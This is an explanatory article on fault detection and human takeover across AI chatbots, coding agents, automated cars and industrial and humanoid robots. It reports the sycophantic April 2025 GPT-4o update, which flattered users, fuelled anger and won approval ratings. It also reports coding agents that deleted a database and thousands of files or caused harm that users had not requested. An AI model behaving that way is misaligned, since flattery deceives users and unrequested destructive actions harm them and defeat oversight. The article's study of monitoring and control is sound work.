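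| Threshold h | Cases to the alarm | Time to the alarm | Failures by then | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156 | 56 seconds | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 304 | 1.8 minutes | 9 | 93 minutes |
| 7 | 456 | 2.7 minutes | 14 | 12 hours |
| 10 | 684 | 4.1 minutes | 21 | 10 days |

Raising the alarm threshold h from 5 to 10 delays the alarm by just over two minutes and makes false alarms about 155 times rarer. The delay grows roughly in proportion to h, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Unless each failure does serious harm, 10 looks like the better choice here.

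Wald's approximation assumes the score stops exactly at the threshold. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) notes that ignoring the overshoot makes the time between false alarms look too short. In this example, a single failure adds 1.1, so the score often lands well above the threshold of 5. The true interval between false alarms is somewhat over 20,000 cases, or about two hours, and the true delay is slightly longer than 304 cases.

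The test depends on knowing both failure rates. Wang and Xie (2022) warn in *Sequential change-point detection* that it performs worse when the real rates differ from the assumed ones. In the example with h = 10, a rise to only 1.5% would take more than two hours to detect. Granjon (2014) advises in *The CUSUM algorithm* setting the test for the smallest change likely to occur.

The calculation also assumes that a person or program immediately marks each case as a success or a failure. If nobody knows about failures until customers complain two days later, the alarm takes two days and four minutes.

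### The overly flattering GPT-4o of April 2025

An update to OpenAI's GPT-4o shows that monitoring can miss a fault when the measurements look good. The model had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and by the time of the update 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

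OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests OpenAI ran before releasing a model update. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them explicitly named sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

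The A/B test was probably not an independent check. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings to compare versions. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on such a test, whether or not it is good for its users. For the same reason, a cumulative sum test on thumbs-down ratings might never have raised an alarm.

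The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI staff watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see clearly that something was wrong. OpenAI doesn't say which signal convinced them. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI therefore noticed the fault about three days after the first release and removed it after about five.

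### Monitoring practice since then

After the reversal, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates.

Other developers have moved towards testing live systems as well as versions awaiting release. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. One began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to the wrong type of server. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

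Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed. The company then promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

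The earlier example suggests that the slow part was recognising bad answers, not counting them. Suppose a program had correctly marked every answer as good or bad, and the fault had raised the share of bad answers from 1% to 1.8%. At 10,000 answers an hour and with h = 10, the cumulative sum test would have raised the alarm in about half an hour.

Users also led Anthropic to three problems in Claude Code in the spring of 2026, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts:

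- **34 days:** The company lowered the model's default reasoning effort on 4 March to make it respond faster, and reversed this on 7 April. Users had complained soon after the change, so most of this delay went on deciding rather than noticing.
- **15 days:** From 26 March, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful. The bug had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff.
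- **4 days:** An instruction to keep answers short, added on 16 April, reduced the quality of the code. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one test.

Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might make the model less capable. These measures are sensible, but there is little evidence that they speed up detection. The 15-day bug appeared about half a year after the company had promised continuous checks in production, and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the problem.

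AI models may be able to do more of this monitoring. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code changes and enough of the surrounding code, it found the bug, whereas Opus 4.6 did not. Wu has a model review the previous day's output, and it has caught real faults, including a fabrication. It has also wrongly reported that a text was cut off, so a reviewing model's reports need checking too.

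Automated checks are much better at catching a repeat of a known fault than a new one. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring. To find new kinds of fault, Wu spends 30 minutes a week reading the agent's output as a user would, and this still finds more than the automated checks do.

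## Handing control to a person in time

After someone notices a fault, a person often has to take over from the software, which can use up the time that early detection saved. Researchers have measured this handover most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves part of the time. Takeover time in these cars runs from the car's request (or from the hazard's appearance, if the car makes no request) until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. Definitions vary, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* notes that what one paper calls "takeover time", another calls "takeover reaction time".

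### Where the seconds go

A handover has five steps. An alert reaches the person, who turns their attention to the task, works out what is happening, decides what to do and acts. The person can lose time at each step. A driver looking at a phone may miss a light on the dashboard. A driver who notices the light still has to look up, judge the speed and distance of the vehicles nearby, choose between braking and steering, put the phone down and get both hands back on the wheel.

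*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of takeovers. Part of the analysis compares pairs of conditions that differed in only one respect, which gives a rough idea of how much time each step can add.

| Step | Comparison | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Visual signal only, instead of a sound | 1.4 s |
| Attention | Eyes closed, instead of alert with no other task | 1.2 s |
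| Understanding | Other traffic, instead of an empty road | 0.5 s |
| Decision | First takeover, instead of the second | 1.0 s |
| Action | Holding a device, instead of having free hands | 1.3 s |

The comparisons match the steps only loosely, because practice, for instance, probably speeds up several steps at once. The figures for the alert, closed eyes and traffic also rest on five or fewer studies each. The delay from holding a device is better supported, and it comes partly from moving the arms. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms took longer than perceiving and understanding the request.

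### How long drivers take

The 129 studies yielded 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown, so it is weak evidence that drivers are slow. Drivers given a longer warning generally took 1.35 seconds more than those given a shorter one, apparently because they used the time to check their mirrors and sit properly. Age made no consistent difference.

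Designing a car around the 2.72-second average would be a mistake. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and the averages leave out participants who never responded. An average also gives little information about the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Suppose individual takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of one second, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long right tail typical of human reaction times. If the car allowed 2.7 seconds, about 43% of drivers would respond too late. One in a hundred would need more than 5.8 seconds, and one in a thousand more than 7.7.

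Some real cars give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars drifted out of their lane when their steering systems reached their limits. One signalled the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The paper repeats the common view that a safe takeover needs at least 2.72 seconds. That figure is really an average, but both signals came much too late by either measure.

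### From touching the controls to driving well

Drivers who take over from an automated car do not drive well immediately. In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024), 58 people in a driving simulator played a puzzle game on a phone until the car gave them five seconds' notice to take over. Across 704 takeovers, steering became steady about eight seconds after the driver took control, and speed became steady after eight to ten seconds. The drivers' skin conductance, a sign of stress, had still not settled when the measurements ended.

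"Steady" here means that the driving had stopped changing. Gruden and colleagues did not compare it with the same people's ordinary driving, so it may still have been worse. Other studies they review found longer times. When drivers had to say "stable" once they felt in full control, the average time ranged from 11.5 to 28.7 seconds across experiments. In another study, about a quarter of drivers still had trouble keeping to their lane more than five minutes later.

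Newer evidence comes from *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), which collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with assistance systems that the driver must supervise. It analysed 6,206 in which the driver carried on in the lane or behind another vehicle. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The median time to resolve the conflict was 2.1 seconds, and about a quarter of the conflicts lasted longer than five seconds.

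Most of these drivers may still have braked hard enough. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is three seconds. Braking steadily at 1.7 m/s² relative to the car ahead is just enough to avoid a crash, but the time to collision starts to rise at once only if the braking exceeds 3.3 m/s² (the closing speed squared, divided by the gap). Braking between these two values therefore avoids a crash but still counts as a worsening. The data do show that the danger often peaks after the person has taken over, which is a reason to keep automatic emergency braking ready during those seconds.

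### Why watching is harder than doing

A person taking over from an automated car must first work out how fast the nearby cars are going and put their hands on the wheel, which someone already steering has done. They also have less recent practice and may not have been watching the road. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, a typical urgent takeover takes about 1.6 seconds when the driver's job includes monitoring the road, and 2.2 seconds when the car also does the monitoring.

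Automation complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system and its output, typically because the system rarely fails. It tends to get worse as the system improves, because the longer people go without seeing a failure, the less they expect one. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reviews the research and cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, simulated industrial monitoring and the grounding of a passenger ship. It concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures.

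### The death in Tempe

The NTSB was investigating a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using to test its driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
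|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still on hold | Looks up |
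| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they added the one-second hold, during which the operator was the safeguard.

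The system did not alert the operator when the hold began. An alert then would have left her 1.2 seconds, less than half the average takeover time in the experiments, so the arrangement could work only if she saw the pedestrian herself. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But this operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down.

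Uber had removed other safeguards before that night. It switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber went from two operators per car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage.

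The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Watching television at the wheel may be misconduct rather than complacency, but that does little to excuse Uber. In the ten months to February 2018, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it seldom checked. A safety measure that depends on people staying alert should allow for behaviour the company has already seen that often.

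When testing resumed in December 2018, each car again had two operators, and a camera system alerted them if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second hold. According to Uber's own simulation, the updated software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Approving an agent's actions one by one

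Software agents can hand control to a person before they act. Many coding agents stop at each command and wait for the user to approve it. The user can take as long as they like to decide, but paying attention is still difficult.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous. In a more informative controlled test, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a second program reviews each command, blocked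 89% of the same commands.

The 13.6% is best treated as approximate, because the testers had none of their own work at stake and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. But the gap is very large. The testers also added little to the check. In the published counts, the check alone stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the check and the testers together would have stopped 943.

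Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about a certain kind of command.

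People who let an AI agent work without approving each step may still be supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median lasts about 45 seconds. Anthropic suggests that newcomers check each step in advance, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong.

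That is plausible, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure whether users catch the dangerous actions. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for interrupting, the most common was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage was not among the five reasons listed. Users who approve everything automatically can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would probably rise even if attention did not. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, human involvement was also less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

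Selective intervention therefore looks like the better way to steer a long task that is drifting off course. It offers little protection against a destructive command that finishes in seconds, and routine approval evidently offers little either. Asking people only about actions that nobody can undo is more promising. Anthropic estimates, again using Claude's own classifications, that such actions make up 0.8% of agents' actions. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would ask a person roughly four times.

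Users seem to engage more with larger decisions. They reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, though many of these rejections probably concern preferences and not safety. Asking users less often may not be enough, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. The request probably also needs to state what the command would destroy, since this is rarely obvious from a line of code. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

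### Which accidents a person can still stop

A person can prevent the harm if the time between the alert and the harm is longer than the takeover time plus the time needed to bring the system under control. A distracted driver who has to steer through a hazard needs roughly 11 seconds on average (2.7 to take over and about eight to steer steadily). The one-in-a-hundred slow driver from the earlier example needs nearer 14. A driver who only has to brake needs less time. Two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues cite roughly agree with these figures. One judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and the other considered ten seconds adequate.

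| Situation | Time available | Can a person prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Car asks for help as it leaves its lane | About 0.5 s | No |
| Tempe, with an alert as soon as the software registered the emergency | 1.2 s | Very unlikely |
| Tempe, with an attentive operator | 2 to 4 s | Probably |
| Planned handover with a countdown | 60 s | Usually |
| Agent deletes PocketOS's database | 9 s | Only by refusing the command beforehand |
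| Agent deletes 48,000 files | 103 s | Partly |
| Delivery robot stuck on railway tracks | About 15 minutes | Yes, if somebody can get there |

The driving figures don't carry over directly to agents. A user who checks on an agent after ten minutes may have to read dozens of commands to know whether anything is wrong, which could take far longer than a glance at the road. Remote staff who help many vehicles face a similar delay, because they have to understand a scene they haven't been following. When there is the least time to react, the machine has to brake or block the command while the person is still working out what has happened.

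## Stopping industrial and humanoid robots

A factory robot can hit someone before anyone nearby understands what is happening. Its best-known safeguard is the emergency stop, usually a red button, which halts the machine's dangerous motion and overrides its other functions. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the British edition of the international standard ISO 13850, requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. On a two-legged robot, a stop that simply cuts the power can increase the risk, because the robot falls.

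### The three stop categories

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops by what happens to the motors' power supply. *Stop Categories*, by the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, summarizes the definitions.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off | Machines that come to rest quickly and safely without power |
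| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then power goes off | Off | Heavy or fast machines that need their motors to brake |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine and hold it still | On | Pauses, and positions that only a powered motor can hold |

The choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. Category 0 removes the power without relying on the software, which is an advantage when the software may be at fault. But Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops* points out that the machine then keeps moving until friction overcomes its inertia, which could cause an injury or make one worse.

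If a heavy carriage is moving at 1 metre per second and only friction slows it, at 0.5 m/s², it coasts for two seconds and travels a metre. If the motors brake it at 3.3 m/s², it stops in 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres, so Category 1 is much better for this carriage. Many robot arms reduce this difference with mechanical brakes that engage when the power is cut. The US electrical standard, NFPA 79, allowed only Category 0 for emergency stops until a 2002 revision added Category 1.

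Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies because the motors could still move the machine. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, describes robots that make a Category 2 stop whenever a person enters their area. The robot stands still under power while sensors track the person, and it may resume by itself once everyone has left. If it moves before then, it is stopped immediately. Keeping the power on saves time at each restart and reduces wear on the switches. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, is therefore too narrow in reserving Category 2 for changes of operating mode.

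### Injuries that a stop button cannot prevent

ABB's *Safety manual for robot* calls the emergency stop a complementary measure that cannot replace safeguards such as fences and sensors. Accident records support this. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes how Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, climbed into a storage rack in January 1979 to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle struck him from behind and killed him instantly, and nobody found his body for half an hour.

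In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot and accidentally started it, and it crushed him to death. Unhooking the fence would have cut the power, but his colleagues didn't know this and had to watch until someone managed to switch the robot off. A stop button they recognised might have shortened the crushing, though it could hardly have prevented the first blow.

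OSHA describes several other accidents with possible causes, which show what would have worked better than a button:

| What happened | Why a button was little use | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A worker entered the area of a running robot, whose back end pinned the worker against a post | The worker was already within reach when the robot moved | A gate or sensor that stops the robot on entry |
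| A colleague accidentally switched on a robot during a repair | The arm struck as soon as power returned | Locking the power off during repairs |
| A worker cleaned a dirty sensor, and the robot resumed its path | The cleaning itself restarted the robot | No servicing in automatic mode without safeguards |
| A robot made an unexpected movement while a worker was programming it | The worker did not know the program's next motion | A hand-held switch that allows motion only while the worker holds it |

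An OSHA presentation adds a case in which a robot completed an automatic cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail.

The timing explains most of these cases. An arm moving at 1 metre per second reaches a person half a metre away in half a second. If that person takes a second to find and press the stop button, they are too late even if the arm stops instantly. OSHA's manual therefore recommends a limit of 25 centimetres per second during programming, which gives the person two seconds at the same distance.

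Programmers also use an enabling device, a three-position switch that allows the robot to move only while they hold it in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot. A startled person is likely to do one or the other, so they don't have to decide to stop the robot.

Stopping a robot may also leave a worker trapped between the arm and a post. Reversing the arm might free the worker. ISO 13850 sets no requirements for reversal, but a manufacturer can include it in the emergency stop.

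OSHA cites studies from Sweden and Japan in which many robot accidents happened during installation, testing, programming or maintenance, when people often have to work within the robot's reach. These accidents show that people inside the guarded area have to be protected before the robot moves towards them. The records can't be used to work out how often emergency stops help, because when a stop works in time, there is usually no accident to record.

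### How far away the robot must start to stop

A sensor can stop the robot without waiting for a person to react. In speed and separation monitoring, a scanner or camera tracks how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before they can touch it. The protective separation distance, S, is the gap at which the stop must begin. In simplified form:

**S = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances**

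The reaction time here is the robot's, from detection until braking starts. The allowances cover a hand that reaches ahead of the body and errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, travels 0.15 metres while braking, and needs 0.3 metres of allowances:

- **Person:** 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
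- **Robot before braking:** 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
- **Robot while braking:** 0.15 m
- **Allowances:** 0.30 m
- **Total:** 1.19 m

More than half of this distance comes from the person's walking. Each extra tenth of a second the robot takes to stop adds 16 centimetres, plus any extra distance the robot itself travels. If worn brakes doubled both the stopping time and the stopping distance, the robot would need 1.82 metres, and a scanner still set to 1.19 metres would trigger too late. OSHA advises employers to keep checking stopping performance and safety distances after installation.

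Slowing the robot down helps more than its own movement would suggest, because a slower robot also needs less time to stop. With the same braking force, the distance changes like this:

| Robot's speed | Stopping time | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.61 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.79 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.19 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 0.6 s | 2.22 m |

The calculated distance is too short if someone moves faster than the assumed speed. For a person running at 3 m/s, the robot in the main example would need a distance of 1.75 metres.

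### Limiting force when contact is allowed

Keeping workers and robots apart is impractical when they have to handle the same part. The alternative is to allow contact and limit how hard the robot can press or strike. Some robots are too light or slow to do much damage. Others have sensors in their joints and stop when they measure too much force.

The force a robot may exert on a person depends on the body part and the kind of contact. In transient contact, the body part can move away, as when a robot arm knocks a shoulder in open space. In quasi-static contact, the body part is trapped, as when a gripper presses a hand against a table. The limits OSHA cites are meant to avoid pain, and robots should not touch the face, temples or throat at all.

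A simple model shows how a force limit becomes a speed limit. If the body part acts like a spring, all the energy of the impact goes into compressing it, and the peak force is:

**F = v × √(k × m)**

Here v is the closing speed, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m is the effective mass, which is the product of the two colliding masses divided by their sum. Suppose a robot with a moving mass of 10 kilograms hits a person's chest, which behaves like a 40-kilogram mass behind a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The effective mass is 8 kilograms. If we assume a force limit of 280 newtons, the robot can move at no more than 0.63 m/s. At 1.0 m/s, the peak force would be about 450 newtons.

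Engineers still have to measure the contact, because a sharp edge concentrates the same force on a smaller area. A force-limited arm can also be dangerous if it holds a blade. OSHA warns that even robots with a 3-kilogram payload can be part of very dangerous applications.

The current edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, covers both methods. Posch explains that this 2025 edition has one part for the robot and another for the complete system. The second part includes the separation distances and contact limits that ISO had published separately in ISO/TS 15066. It also no longer describes robots as "collaborative", only applications, since the same arm may be harmless with a soft gripper and dangerous with a drill. OSHA's manual still follows the 2011 edition, but it already describes the common combination of the two methods, in which the robot runs fast while nobody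 is near and, when someone approaches, slows to a speed at which contact is acceptable.

### Keeping the stop circuit separate from the motion software

The software that plans a robot's motion is complicated and changes often, so engineers put the stop functions in separate hardware. This is typically a safety controller that reads the emergency stop, the scanners and the speed of the joints. If a reading crosses a limit, the controller stops the motors regardless of what the planning software has commanded. OSHA notes that these safety-related parts must meet stricter design and testing requirements than the rest of the control system.

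This separation matters more when the planner is a learned model, because its developers cannot list or test every motion it might produce. With an independent stop circuit, they have to prove that the circuit will measure the arm's speed and stop the arm, rather than that the model will never swing it too fast. The circuit is also external to the planner, as ISO/IEC's definition of controllability requires. Training the planner to halt near people would not meet that requirement.

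But the circuit enforces only the limits engineers set. An arm can stay within its permitted speed and area and still pour acid into the wrong container.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* makes the opposite criticism of such circuits, that they stop robots unnecessarily. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety vendor FORT Robotics, argues there that they assume the worst case because they have too little information about the surroundings. He proposes a middle layer that takes account of the robot's balance, the floor and the number of people nearby, and slows or reroutes the robot before a full stop becomes necessary.

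Software that can interpret a crowded room could reduce the number of violent stops, though a company that sells safety systems has an obvious commercial interest in the idea. Such software is also hard to verify. A reasonable compromise is to let it make the robot move more cautiously, but never let it cancel a stop from the simpler circuit.

### Why a balancing robot has no safe state with the power off

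Cutting the power to a robot arm on a fixed base usually brings it to a safe state. A humanoid falls when its power is cut, because it has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. ISO uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include humanoids, some four-legged robots, and wheeled machines that balance.

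The fall can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Digit 5, a humanoid made by the US company Agility Robotics, is about 1.8 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Launches Digit 5*). If it toppled like a rigid pole with its weight spread evenly, its fall would release about 1,100 joules, and its head would hit the floor at 7.3 m/s. For comparison, 10 kilograms of robot arm moving at 1 m/s carry 5 joules. A real humanoid would probably fold at the knees and hips and hit less hard, but it could still strike anyone within about 1.8 metres.

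Agility Robotics ran into this problem with earlier versions of Digit, as its *Built for the Real World* recounts. The company first relied on a remote emergency stop, then added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication between the two failed, the robot fell, so the safety device had created a new hazard. The company then added an onboard safety controller that can step in when the main control system makes a bad decision. It also added a Category 1 stop, which works even when communication is lost. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes how this stop keeps the power on until the robot can come to a controlled halt without falling over.

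Category 1 is the only suitable stop for a humanoid, provided the robot ends in a posture it can hold without power. A Category 0 stop makes it fall, and a Category 2 stop leaves its motors powered.

A Category 1 stop is less dependable on a walking humanoid than on a fixed arm. If an arm fails to brake properly, its safety controller can cut the power as a last resort. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, so the stop depends on the balancing software even when that software has failed. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety controller meets performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades for safety functions. That rating covers the controller's functions and does not guarantee that the legs will complete a stop after a slip or a broken joint.

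### The Digit 5 and its unfinished standard

In May 2025, Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, said that no humanoid was yet "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without touching the same objects (Tech Briefs, 2025). Wheeled warehouse robots already share space with people by keeping their distance from everything. Wise argued that a humanoid can't simply do the same, because its value lies in touching things.

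Agility Robotics introduced its Digit 5 humanoid robot on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). The robot detects people and avoids them, stops or sits down, according to the announcement as quoted in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). In the company's promotional video, it lowers itself when a person comes round a corner. It also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

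Customers want this for a practical reason. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Bloomberg (reprinted in Claims Journal) that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass walls.

Once the walls are removed, detecting people becomes a safety function, and in Digit 5 a learned model does the detecting. The safety controller may be independent of the motion planner, but it cannot respond to a person the model misses. If each of those 150 robots met people 200 times a day and the model missed one encounter in 10,000, there would be three misses a day. Most would be harmless because the robot would usually be heading somewhere else, but the example shows how low the error rate has to be. Agility wants developers to measure such failures before release and to keep checking the model's performance in use. It is also helping to write a technical specification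 on AI in safety functions.

Agility Robotics' record so far provides little evidence about how its humanoids would work without barriers. Its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but the company said that every humanoid it had deployed worked behind barriers. Claims Journal also notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable than similar machines on wheels and pose a bigger risk near people.

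There is also no finished standard to test Digit 5 against. ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun consulting its members on a draft. A wider ISO vote and final approval were still to come. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work. If the committee keeps to that schedule, it will finish in mid-2028, about a year after Agility's first customers are due to receive Digit 5.

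The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a shop or a home. A second part will cover how companies install the robots for particular jobs. Manufacturers have a large role in writing the draft, and an Agility employee is the project leader in the US delegation. Manufacturers know a great deal about how these robots fall, but they also have products to sell under the rules they are writing. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline that would produce these standards by 2028, including some on safety.

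### Freezing, kneeling, sitting or putting down the load

A humanoid can respond to a person or a fault in several ways, and each leaves a different risk.

| Response | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze while standing | Quickest, with the least extra movement | Needs power and working balance to stay up |
| Kneel | Lowers the body, so a fall does less harm | May still need power to stay upright |
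| Sit | Can be stable with the power off | Takes longer and may block the way |
| Put down the load first | Removes a weight that could fall | Needs more time and a clear surface |

A humanoid needs a greater separation distance to sit down before a person reaches it than to stop and stand still. Suppose a humanoid walking at 1.0 m/s reacts in 0.1 seconds, takes one second and half a metre to stop, and needs two more seconds to sit. Using the person's walking speed and the allowances given earlier, it must detect an approaching person at 2.7 metres to be standing still in time, and at 5.9 metres to be seated. It may not be able to detect someone that early if they come around a blind corner.

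Freezing therefore seems right when someone is only passing, and Tangermann describes Digit 5 as standing still in that case. It is less suitable for a long wait, because a frozen humanoid still has to balance. A shove or a failed joint could make it fall, and a battery that lasts 90 minutes in use will eventually run out. If a person will be working beside the robot, sitting is safer, since it has less far to fall and may not need power to hold its position. However, a seated robot weighing 129 kilograms is an obstacle on a shared walkway or in front of a fire exit.

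A load complicates all of these ways of stopping. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms) and reach more than seven feet high. If it sits down with a full bin, the bin shifts the robot's balance and could land on somebody. Putting the bin on a shelf first would be better when there is time, but it adds several seconds of movement near a person. Dropping the bin is quick but sensible only if nobody is underneath. When the stop is urgent, the robot should probably stop walking first, then lower itself and the load together without letting go.

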